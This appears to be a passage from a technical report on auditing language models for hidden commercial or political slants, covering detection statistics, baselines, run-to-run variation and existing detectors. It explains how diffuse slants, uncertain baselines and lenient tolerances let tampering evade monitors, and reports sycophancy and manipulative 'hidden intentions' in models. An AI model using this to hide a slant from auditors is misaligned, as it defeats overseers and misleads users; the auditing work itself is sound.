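The top row comes from the formula for 5% false positives and 80% power, and assumes that every subject leans the same way. The other rows apply the detection boundary, which strictly holds only in the limit of very large *n*. Multiplying the first two columns gives the total shift at which each kind of tampering becomes detectable, about 280 standard errors when the change is spread over every subject and 4.3 when it is confined to one. A diffuse slant can therefore produce a much larger total shift before anyone can detect it.

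The higher criticism test goes back to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of her 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until an older colleague points out that she should expect 12.5 by chance alone. Tukey suggested asking whether the number of significant results is surprising. Donoho and Jin's version makes this comparison at many significance levels and uses the most surprising result. They prove that it succeeds wherever the theoretically best test would, without needing to know how many scores are affected or how strongly.

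*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) extends these results to regression and shows when more familiar tests are enough. Analysis of variance, which pools the squares of all the scores, is essentially optimal when at least √*n* of them are affected, or 100 out of 10,000. A test based on the largest score is optimal when no more than about *n*^(1/4) are affected, or 10 out of 10,000. Each test performs badly in the range where the other is optimal. To detect a single affected subject with 5% false positives and 80% power, analysis of variance needs a shift of about 19 standard errors, while the largest-score test needs a little over 5, somewhat more than the limiting value of 4.3 in the table.

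Squaring catches slants that point in different directions on different subjects, but it is less sensitive than a plain average when they all point the same way. If all 10,000 subjects are affected, the shift in each must be about 0.19 standard errors to be detected by pooling squares, compared with 0.03 for a plain average. An auditor who has a particular principal in mind knows which direction to look in and should use that knowledge.

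### The square-root law

Research on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking files, leads to a limit on how much a slant can change without being detected. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states the *square-root law*, which is that the amount of information someone can hide securely grows only with the square root of the space available. In the simplest version, a picture has *n* independent pixels and the hidden message alters about *m* of them, slightly changing how often a pixel is 1. As *n* grows, a detector that just counts the 1s becomes arbitrarily accurate if *m* grows faster than √*n*, while every possible detector becomes arbitrarily inaccurate if *m* grows more slowly.

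We can get the same result from the sample-size formula. With a known baseline, a slant in an even choice becomes detectable at *N* = 1.96/*d*² observed outputs. The number of recommendations it has changed by then is *M* = *N* × *d*, so

*M* = 1.4 × √*N*

An overseer who examines 10,000 recommendations has an 80% chance of noticing a slant that changes about 140 of them. For the same chance of detection, a slant would have to change about 1,400 of a million recommendations, or 14,000 of 100 million. When the volume grows a hundredfold, the manipulator can therefore hide only ten times as many changes. The slant we considered earlier switched 200,000 of 10 million recommendations, which is about 45 times the number needed for an 80% chance of detection, so an overseer with all those records and a perfect baseline would almost certainly notice it.

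The law applies only to the outputs that somebody examines. If the overseer samples 10,000 of 100 million recommendations, a slant of 1.4 points is barely detectable, but it changes 1.4 million recommendations. Keeping records of ordinary use would therefore protect customers better than a short test before release, provided someone can work out what an untampered assistant would have recommended to the same customers.

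Experiments support the law in its original field. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) measured how well four detection methods worked on hidden messages of different sizes and found results that closely matched the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* considers data in which each element depends on the one before, which is more realistic for pictures and perhaps for text.

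The square root law has exceptions. A sender who can reproduce the distribution of innocent files exactly can hide an amount of information proportional to the volume of files, rather than to its square root. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) cautions that the result depends on what a model of steganography allows the sender to do. This exception is of little use for a slant because it requires leaving every statistic of the files unchanged, and an assistant that recommends A more often necessarily changes A's share of recommendations.

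An uncertain baseline is a more serious exception. In *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a third party transmits noise, so the observer no longer knows what ordinary reception looks like. This uncertainty lets the sender exceed the square-root limit. An auditor who is unsure how often an untampered assistant names A has much the same problem.

Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* combined evidence from up to 4,000 pictures at a time. Once the batches were large enough, adding a few more pictures made false positives far rarer. But this relied on a detector whose estimates were right on average for innocent pictures. On some other kinds of picture, the detector overestimated the hidden amount by 0.5% of the maximum or more. A constant error like this looks the same as a small message in every picture, so it produced a large number of false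 alarms in large batches. Adding more pictures made the problem worse, because it reduced the sampling noise but not the error.

An auditor who assumed that an untampered assistant chooses A exactly half the time would risk a false alarm. If the assistant's real rate were 50.5% for reasons unrelated to tampering, a test on 78,400 answers would flag it four times out of five.

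## What should a suspect model be compared with, and how much do untampered runs differ?

An auditor who finds that the purchasing assistant names supplier A in 52% of its answers still needs to know what an untampered assistant would have done. The possible baselines are an earlier version of the model, a clean twin, the same questions about a different supplier, other developers' models, and a written standard of neutrality. All of them can mislead, because models differ for many harmless reasons and a baseline can itself be slanted.

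### Earlier checkpoints and clean twins

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developer saved partway through training. If the assistant named A in 50% of its answers at one checkpoint and 52% at the next, something changed its behaviour in between. Comparing checkpoints is easy if the developer has kept them, but it doesn't distinguish tampering from other changes made between them.

A checkpoint saved after the tampering may also have the slant. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the origin of 32 cognitive biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on its own instruction data and on the other's, then compared the resulting patterns of bias. The patterns depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. If a deliberate slant behaved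 the same way, poisoning the pretraining data would slant every later checkpoint, and comparing any two of them might not reveal it.

Later training doesn't always remove a slant that comes from fine-tuning either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They varied the share of examples with the Democratic answer from 0% to 100%, then trained the models further. Ordinary fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of answers could bring every model back to an even split. But with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a balanced set left the models close to their existing preference. Comparing checkpoints from before and after such a stage would show little difference, even though both were slanted.

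A clean twin avoids this problem if its training starts from a point before the tampering. The suspect data are then the only planned difference between the two models, so a difference in behaviour beyond the usual variation between runs suggests that those data are the cause. Draganov and colleagues made this kind of comparison with students trained on clean answers. But whoever trains the twin needs the developer's data, recipe and computing power, and has to know which data to leave out.

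A twin trained without any text about suppliers could still acquire a slant from mathematics exercises that a slanted model had answered, because preferences can pass between models through unrelated text, as in the Phantom Transfer experiments. Liu and colleagues found the same when they trained smaller "student" models on exercises in common sense, general knowledge and mathematics that "teacher" models with strong opinions had answered. Students whose teachers leaned towards one group of survey respondents agreed with that group more often than students whose teachers leaned the other way. On questions that the teachers' training had covered, the average gap was between 1.5 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on the student model.

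### Swapping the name

An auditor with access to only one model can ask it the same question about another name, as Lamerton and Roger did when they replaced their politician with four others. For the purchasing assistant, the auditor would replace A with an equally good supplier C and see whether C does as well against B. If C does worse, the model favours A over C, but the cause could be better coverage of A on the web or a difference in quality that the auditor overlooked. The test can also miss a slant, for example if C is A's sister company and the preference for A has spread to C, so that both do equally well.

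Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) swaps political sides instead of names. Each pair of prompts makes the same kind of request from two opposing perspectives, such as the Democratic and Republican views of healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair on whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

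Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic rightly treats the top four as similar, since one percentage point is only 13 or 14 pairs.

These scores don't show which party a model favours, which an auditor looking for a hidden principal needs to know. A score of 95% means that about 68 pairs were uneven. The model would be balanced overall if half of those favoured each party and slanted if all 68 favoured one, but the score would be the same in both cases. The auditor would need to count the uneven pairs separately for each side.

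### Other developers' models

Anthropic's scores also allow a comparison between developers, but models from different developers can differ for almost any reason. Anthropic made the comparison as fair as it could, but it ran Claude with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it notes that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. If an outsider finds that one company's model favours supplier A and another company's model does not, the outsider has learned very little about tampering.

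Models from different developers may also share a slant. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. If their perception is right, a left-leaning model would look normal beside the others and a neutral one would look slanted to the right. Models could come to share a slant through similar training text or through training on each other's outputs, as with Liu and colleagues' student models.

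### A written norm

A norm of neutrality doesn't require a second model. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. The evaluation has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

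- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models score about 30% lower. Bias appeared mainly in answers to charged prompts, and strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. A score above zero is therefore not enough to show a slant, and an auditor needs a baseline to compare it with.

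OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of the total would be 1% of the political ones.

The grader reads one answer at a time, so it could give a perfect score to an assistant with a slight slant, such as one that named supplier A 52% of the time. Detecting the slant would require a norm that specifies what share of recommendations each supplier should get. That share is easy to set for two identical suppliers but very hard to set for real ones.

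Whoever writes a norm also decides what counts as neutral. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, trains its models to follow it, and graded them using one of the models under test. Publishing the norm lets outsiders object to what it says, but not to preferences it doesn't mention.

### Variation within one model

Whatever the baseline, the measured difference will include noise from the test itself. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested models with 16 sampling seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices. Changing the seed moved benchmark scores far more than the researchers expected, especially on tests with few questions. Averaging over more material reduces this noise. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares outcomes for Black and White people across several tasks. Across three sampling seeds, the ratio between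 the two groups had a standard deviation of only 0.002 in one model and 0.015 in another.

Even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, inference (running a trained model to produce answers) is often not fully repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling. If two candidates for the next word are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

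At ordinary temperatures, this adds little to the existing randomness, and it averages out over many answers if it is unrelated to suppliers. A lasting difference in hardware or numerical precision between the suspect model and the baseline would not average out, so an auditor should run both on the same equipment where possible.

The wording and answer format of the questions can matter much more. When Liu and colleagues retested their models, mild rewordings, such as adding that there is no right answer, changed the gap between the most Democratic and the most Republican models by at most 15 points. Labelling the options with letters instead of numbers reduced the gap by 4 to 19 points in models with ordinary fine-tuning alone, and by 31 to 60 points after some other kinds of training.

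Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the direction of the effect, because the models had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers regardless of which options they labelled. Order also affected three ordinary instruction-tuned models, whose answers with the options reversed differed from their answers under the other formats on 47% to 51% of questions. An auditor who always lists A before B could easily mistake a preference for the first option for a two-point slant, so auditors should list A first in only half of the requests.

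Grading free-text answers adds more noise. In Anthropic's evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. People agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise, so the automated graders were at least consistent. But an 8% disagreement rate over 1,350 pairs is 108 pairs, about eight times the number that separates the two Claude models.

Many such disagreements will cancel out, and more will if the same grader scores both the suspect model and the baseline. Some will remain, because a grader can treat models differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 and Claude differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was only that the issue was complex, while Claude marked the pair as uneven. If a suspect model dodged more questions than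 its baseline, the choice of grader could create or hide a difference between them.

### Clustered standard errors

Related questions carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so an auditor who ignores how questions are grouped will overestimate how precise the results are. For example, Anthropic's nine types of task all use the same topics, and an auditor might word each supplier request in ten ways.

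Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which correct for this. Let *s*ᵢ be the score on question *i*, *s̄* the average score and *n* the number of questions. The corrected standard error is the square root of

SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over every two different questions *i* and *j* in the same group, counted in both orders. If a high score on one question in a group tends to go with high scores on the others, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, positive and negative products roughly cancel. If all scores within a group are identical, each group counts as a single question.

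Miller's threefold increase in the standard error came from DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions about 588 passages gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only about a tenth, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data.

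Repeated answers to one question also form a group. In Miller's example with evenly spread probabilities, asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repetitions can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the questions stay the same. Similarly, drawing more answers from the same model reduces variance only up to a limit.

### Variation between runs

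A training seed determines the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of newly added parameters. Changing the seed but not the recipe or data produces a slightly different model, and these differences are called between-run variation. An auditor with one suspect model and one clean twin has seen only one run of each, so they can't measure this variation by collecting more answers from the two models.

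Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek. They blamed its disappointing accuracy on the data and built five more datasets to fix it. Then they trained one version three times with different seeds. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, even though the model always chose its most probable next word. Nearly all the effects of data and training recipe they had been interpreting came from single runs and were smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds. The experiment invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

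The usual margin of error for 1,000 questions, about 3.4 points either way, would not have shown how much the runs differ, because it accounts only for the choice of questions. The estimate of variation between runs is also rough. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the runs had almost equal scores, so the third may reflect an occasional training failure rather than the usual variation between runs.

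Other measurements of variation between runs differ widely. Liu and colleagues repeated their political experiment with three seeds. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) reports three runs of a model trained to answer medical questions, and *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results for five seeds on standard tests of language understanding.

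| Work | What the runs differed in | Runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* | quality of medical answers | 3 | about 0.4 points |
| *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* | accuracy on language tasks | 5 | 0.3 to 4.3 points |
| Liu and colleagues | share of answers siding with Democrats | 3 | 1.2 to 7.6 points |
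| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | accuracy on Greek questions | 3 | 4.4 points |

Liu and colleagues' figures are the most relevant to a slant because they measure a lean towards one of two sides. Standard deviations were 1.2 to 2.3 points when fine-tuning was followed by DPO, but 2.5 to 6.4 points when it was followed by a form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns from answers it has sampled itself. The researchers suggest that this sampling adds randomness.

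Differences between seeds can be larger in individual cases. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model's harmfulness score after the same fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Itzhak and colleagues found that some of the cognitive biases they measured were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, though the overall pattern was more stable when they averaged the results from three seeds.

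A statistically significant result can disappear when researchers repeat the training. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), enlarging a training set from 2,000 to 2,348 items changed one model's score by −0.010, with a confidence interval from −0.020 to −0.001. The interval excludes zero, but the effect did not recur when the model was retrained with new seeds. One run per condition remains common because training is expensive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses one seed for each of 104 combinations of model and dataset, and acknowledges that its intervals leave out much of the variation between runs.

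Some behaviours vary much less than others. All three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models reasoned in Greek, with median lengths between 132 and 152 words, even though their accuracy varied widely. An auditor would do best with a measure of favouritism that is similarly stable across clean runs, but has to train several clean models to find out which measures are stable.

### Ten clean twins

Suppose an auditor trains ten clean twins of the purchasing assistant, with different seeds, and their rates of naming A have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The suspect model is one more run, and the auditor wants to know whether it could plausibly belong with the twins. With *k* twins and a standard deviation of *s*, the suspect stands out at the 5% level if it differs from the twins' mean by more than

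*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and is 2.26 for ten twins. It would be 1.96 if the auditor knew the true standard deviation, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. The 1/*k* term allows for the uncertainty in the twins' mean. The threshold is therefore 2.26 × 1.5 × √1.1, or about 3.6 points.

This calculation assumes that the runs follow a bell curve and that the auditor has drawn so many outputs that sampling noise has vanished. With *n* outputs from each model, the auditor has to replace *s* by √(*s*² + *p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which gives these thresholds for an even choice:

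| Outputs from each model | Sampling noise | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 12.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 3.6 points |

Drawing more than about 10,000 outputs improves the test very little. With a 3.6-point threshold, the test would detect a two-point slant only about one time in five, and the slant would have to be about 5 points for the test to reach 80% power.

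The earlier figure of 9,800 outputs per model for a two-point slant assumed that all clean models have the same rate. If clean runs vary by 1.5 points, a test based on that assumption would find a difference between two clean twins 53% of the time. With a million outputs from each, it would do so 95% of the time, because larger samples make real but harmless differences easier to detect.

Using twenty twins would lower the threshold to 3.2 points, but no number of twins could bring it below 2.9, because the suspect is still a single run. Using only three twins would raise it to 7.5 points. With one twin, the auditor can't estimate the variation and has to borrow a figure from elsewhere. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, gives a rule for this case: two single runs must differ by 2.77 standard deviations, which would be 4.2 points here. The paper warns that even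 its own estimates, from six seeds, are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

The result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If it were 0.4 points, as in the medical experiment, the threshold would be just under 1 point and a two-point slant would nearly always be detected. If it were 4.4 points, the threshold would be more than 10 points. With ten twins, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point slant requires a standard deviation of about 0.6 points or less. Most of the measured values are higher, though none come from choices between suppliers.

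An auditor can sometimes reduce the variation by starting the twins from a late checkpoint, so that they share all the earlier randomness. The auditor then has to trust that checkpoint, and the suspect model must have come from it too. Testing several suspect models also helps. If the same tampered data went into four separately trained assistants, their average would need to differ from that of the ten twins by only about 2 points to stand out. A manipulator who wants a slant to persist over several model versions therefore gives the auditor more models to test.

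Swapping A's name for those of similar suppliers might also help. If clean runs differ mainly in something general, such as how strongly they prefer large firms, subtracting a model's preference for similar suppliers from its preference for A would remove much of the variation between them. If each run has its own arbitrary favourites, the subtraction would add noise instead. The seed experiments above don't show which is more common.

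### From a difference to tampering

A model that stands out at the 5% level may be the one clean model in twenty that does so by chance. A difference that recurs in further runs is real, but it may still be unintended. When Liu and colleagues trained one model on a set with 60% Democratic answers, it sided with Democrats on 72% of the questions the set covered, compared with 26% when the set had 40% Democratic answers. If the same ratio held near 50%, a set with 51% favourable examples would be enough to produce a two-point slant. An imbalance that small could arise without anyone intending it and would probably go unnoticed.

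Comparing the suspect model with clean twins can trace the slant to a particular dataset, but that dataset might contain either poisoned examples or honest reviews by customers who preferred A.

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o is a well-documented case of a diffuse change that nobody intended. OpenAI released it to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The change had no trigger, but it was strong enough for users to notice, so it was not a slight slant.

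OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

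Before release, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some people the new version and others the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and none of OpenAI's release evaluations measured it. OpenAI released the update because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions.

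OpenAI had a good baseline because it could compare the update directly with the previous version. But its A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating, so flattery could look like an improvement. Testing with more users would have made the misleading result more precise without correcting it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. Afterwards it committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes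 along with their known limitations.

Announcements of model updates should help outside auditors who use an earlier version as their baseline. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, each combining many small adjustments, and any of them could explain a difference between versions. Giving more weight to testers' impressions would help less against a slanted purchasing assistant, because its individual answers all look normal.

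## How well do existing tests find slants and triggers?

Existing tests are good at detecting that a model has changed, and some can locate a strong triggered behaviour if the auditor can inspect the model's internal activity. They are poor at finding a slight slant towards an unknown principal. No single output reveals such a slant, so detectors that examine outputs one at a time miss it. Most tests that compare many outputs flag any change, harmless or not.

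### Judging one output at a time

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether automated detectors can recognise "hidden intentions", which are covert goals in a model's output that can steer what users believe or do. Their ten categories are strategic vagueness, false authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, unsafe code, commercial manipulation, political manipulation, telling users what they already believe, emotional manipulation, and disinformation. Hidden intentions can be deliberate, but ordinary training can also produce them. The slanted purchasing assistant would come under commercial manipulation.

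The test set has 4,000 prompts, 400 for each category. Two small models answered them under instructions that produced the manipulation only when a prompt touched on a chosen topic. Half of the prompts did. The researchers therefore knew which answers were manipulated. They also made the manipulation obvious and confined it to a single reply, so a detector that failed here would probably do worse in a real audit.

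Conventional classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, performed poorly on topics that were not in their training data. Their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found and runs from 0 to 1, fell below 0.15 for several categories. They also flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

Language models did better as judges, especially when the researchers described the kind of manipulation to look for. These are the averages over the ten categories for four of the judges:

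| Judge | Missed, category given | False alarms, category given | Missed, no category | False alarms, no category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 15% | 8% | 40% | 4% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

When not told which category of manipulation to look for, o3 missed more than half of the manipulated answers, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the clean ones. Some of these false alarms may have been correct, because an answer could contain a manipulation other than the one the researchers had arranged, but that doesn't explain the misses. Giving GPT-4.1 all ten definitions at once cut its misses to 9% but raised its false alarms to 29%. With no category, the newer GPT-5.4 had a false-alarm rate of 10%, lower than GPT-4.1's, but a higher miss rate of 27%.

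Models that reason before answering were not consistently better judges. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one such model, QwQ-32B, and found that it often justified manipulative answers as harmless.

### Rare outputs and false alarms

Half of the answers in this test set were manipulated, but in ordinary use the share could be tiny. This matters for a detector's *flagging precision*, which is the share of flagged outputs that really are manipulated. If π is the share of all outputs that are manipulated, then

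flagging precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

where sensitivity is the share of manipulated outputs that the detector flags. Take a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, which is better than any judge in the table. If one output in 10,000 is manipulated, a million outputs contain 100 manipulated ones, and the detector produces

- correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
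- false flags: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- flagging precision: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94%

More than 99% of the flags are therefore false. A person spending one minute on each flag would need about 168 hours to find 95 manipulated outputs. Even if the test caught every manipulated output, its precision would rise only to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

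With GPT-4.1's average error rates when it was given the category, precision would be about 0.09%. Precision falls steeply even when manipulation is much more common. For excessive caution, Srivastav and colleagues report that 82% of GPT-4.1's flags were correct when half of the answers were manipulated. By the same formula, only about 19% would be correct if 5% were manipulated.

Checking every flagged output with a second detector would raise precision to 47% if it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently. It would keep 90 of the 95 correct flags and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both detectors are likely to misjudge the same difficult outputs.

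Knowing the trigger condition helps more than a better detector. If every test prompt meets the condition and the behaviour appears in 70% of the outputs, more than 99% of the outputs the same detector flags will be manipulated, because manipulated outputs are no longer rare. The auditors of Lamerton and Roger's models mostly didn't know the trigger condition, and found little without it.

### Why a slant defeats single-output judging

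A diffuse slant is hard to find because a changed output looks exactly like an unchanged one, not because changed outputs are rare. A two-point slant towards supplier A changes 2 in every 100 supplier recommendations, which is 200 times the rate in the example above.

Of every 100 answers from the slanted assistant, 52 name A. An untampered assistant would have named A in 50, so at most 2 of the 52 are due to the tampering. A detector that flagged every answer naming A would have a flagging precision of at most 2 ÷ 52, or 3.8%. No judge, however capable, could do better by reading the answers unless the tampering had also left some other mark, such as an odd style.

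An auditor could still use a judge to measure a slant by having it record which side each answer favours, then comparing the totals for the suspect model and the baseline. With GPT-4.1's error rates of 12% and 10%, a two-point difference would shrink to about 1.6 points, and the auditor would need about 1.6 times as many outputs as with an error-free judge. Srivastav and colleagues leave this kind of auditing across many interactions to future work.

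### Model Equality Testing

Other tests never ask whether an output is manipulative. They ask whether two collections of outputs could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed theirs for customers who want to know whether an online service is really running the model it advertises. It works like this:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
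2. The auditor draws an average of ten continuations per prompt from each model, or 250 per model, each up to 50 tokens long.
3. For every two continuations of the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is their similarity.
4. The distance between the models is the average similarity within the first collection, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.
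5. The auditor repeats the calculation many times with both collections drawn from the reference model, and flags the suspect if its distance is larger than 95% of these.

If two models are the same, their continuations resemble each other as much as continuations from a single model do, and the distance is close to zero. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that ran at reduced numerical precision or carried a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. It had much less power against the mildest reduction in precision.

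When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model for a single pass over 1,000 examples, the test also detected the change more than half the time. It did so even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. Tampering that slants an assistant towards A might therefore show up in its responses to prompts that have nothing to do with suppliers.

Detecting the slant itself would be much harder. If the auditor asks for a one-word choice between A and B, and the models name A with probabilities *p* and *p* + *d*, the distance is 2*d*², which is only 0.0008 for a two-point slant. Even if the auditor used all 250 answers from each model in a single comparison of how often each names A, a two-point slant would raise the chance of a flag from 5% to just 7%, and a one-point slant would leave it below 6%.

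Spreading the answers over 25 prompts makes a slant even harder to detect, because the test squares the difference on each prompt and so ignores that every prompt leans the same way. The test would need roughly 29,000 answers per model to detect a two-point slant with 80% power, and 115,000 to detect a one-point slant. Counting how often each model names A takes about a third as many answers, but the auditor has to suspect A in advance.

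### The behaviour-shift test and its tolerance

The betting test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* looks at one behaviour at a time, so it requires a program that scores each output for that behaviour. The main experiment measured toxicity. The researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. Each test used up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When each original model was compared with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

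We can work out what the same test would need for the supplier example. The auditor sends each request to both models and bets that the suspect will name A more often. On 26% of requests only the suspect names A, on 24% only the baseline does, and on the rest they agree. The best bet is 4% of the stake, which then grows by an average of

0.26 × ln 1.04 + 0.24 × ln 0.96 ≈ 0.0004

or 0.04% per request. The stake takes about 7,500 requests to grow from 1 to 20, the point at which the test flags the suspect. A one-point slant takes about 30,000. The published test, which has to learn the best bet, would need somewhat more.

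The test applies the auditor's tolerance, ε, by dividing the stake by *e*^ε after each prompt, so a difference must be large enough to make the stake grow despite these reductions. One way to choose ε is to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when only its sampling settings change. For toxicity in Llama 3, this gave 0.0038. At that strict setting, the test could still distinguish the original model from versions the researchers had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks.

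A tolerance of 0.0038 would hide the two-point slant. The stake would lose 0.38% per request and gain at most 0.04%, so it would shrink on average however long the auditor continued. In an even choice, the slant would have to exceed about 6 points for the stake to gain more than it lost. An auditor of suppliers would have to work out a new tolerance, since this one comes from toxicity scores, but the calculation shows that a tolerance that sounds strict can easily hide a slight slant.

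The researchers say their test isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes such as triggered backdoors, which may never appear in general testing.

### Tracking token probabilities

Newer methods need far fewer outputs because they use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the auditor collects ten sets from each of the two models being compared and averages the values for each token. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two models' averages. To check whether this difference is larger than expected by chance, a program shuffles the sets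 between the models many times and recalculates it.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five models, some changed by only one step of fine-tuning on a single example. An altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost 14 cents with the new method and $146 with Model Equality Testing. The main drawback is that only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these values.

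If the probability of A on a supplier request rises from 50% to 52%, its logarithm rises by about 0.04. Ten readings from each model would be enough to detect this change if the values varied by no more than about 0.03 between identical requests. Detecting a one-point slant with the same number of readings would require the variation to be at most half as large. But the rule that Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor live services ignored any average difference below 1, which is 25 times the 0.04 change. They set this threshold high because they could not check which alarms were true.

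Chauvin and colleagues' later method looks for inputs on which two tokens are tied for most likely, and it needs only the model's output tokens, not their probabilities. They report that, with hourly checks costing about $2 a year, the method scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the best existing method that also used only outputs. They found at least one tied input on 78% of 131 commercial services, which makes the method more widely usable than reading probabilities.

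### A change is not yet a slant

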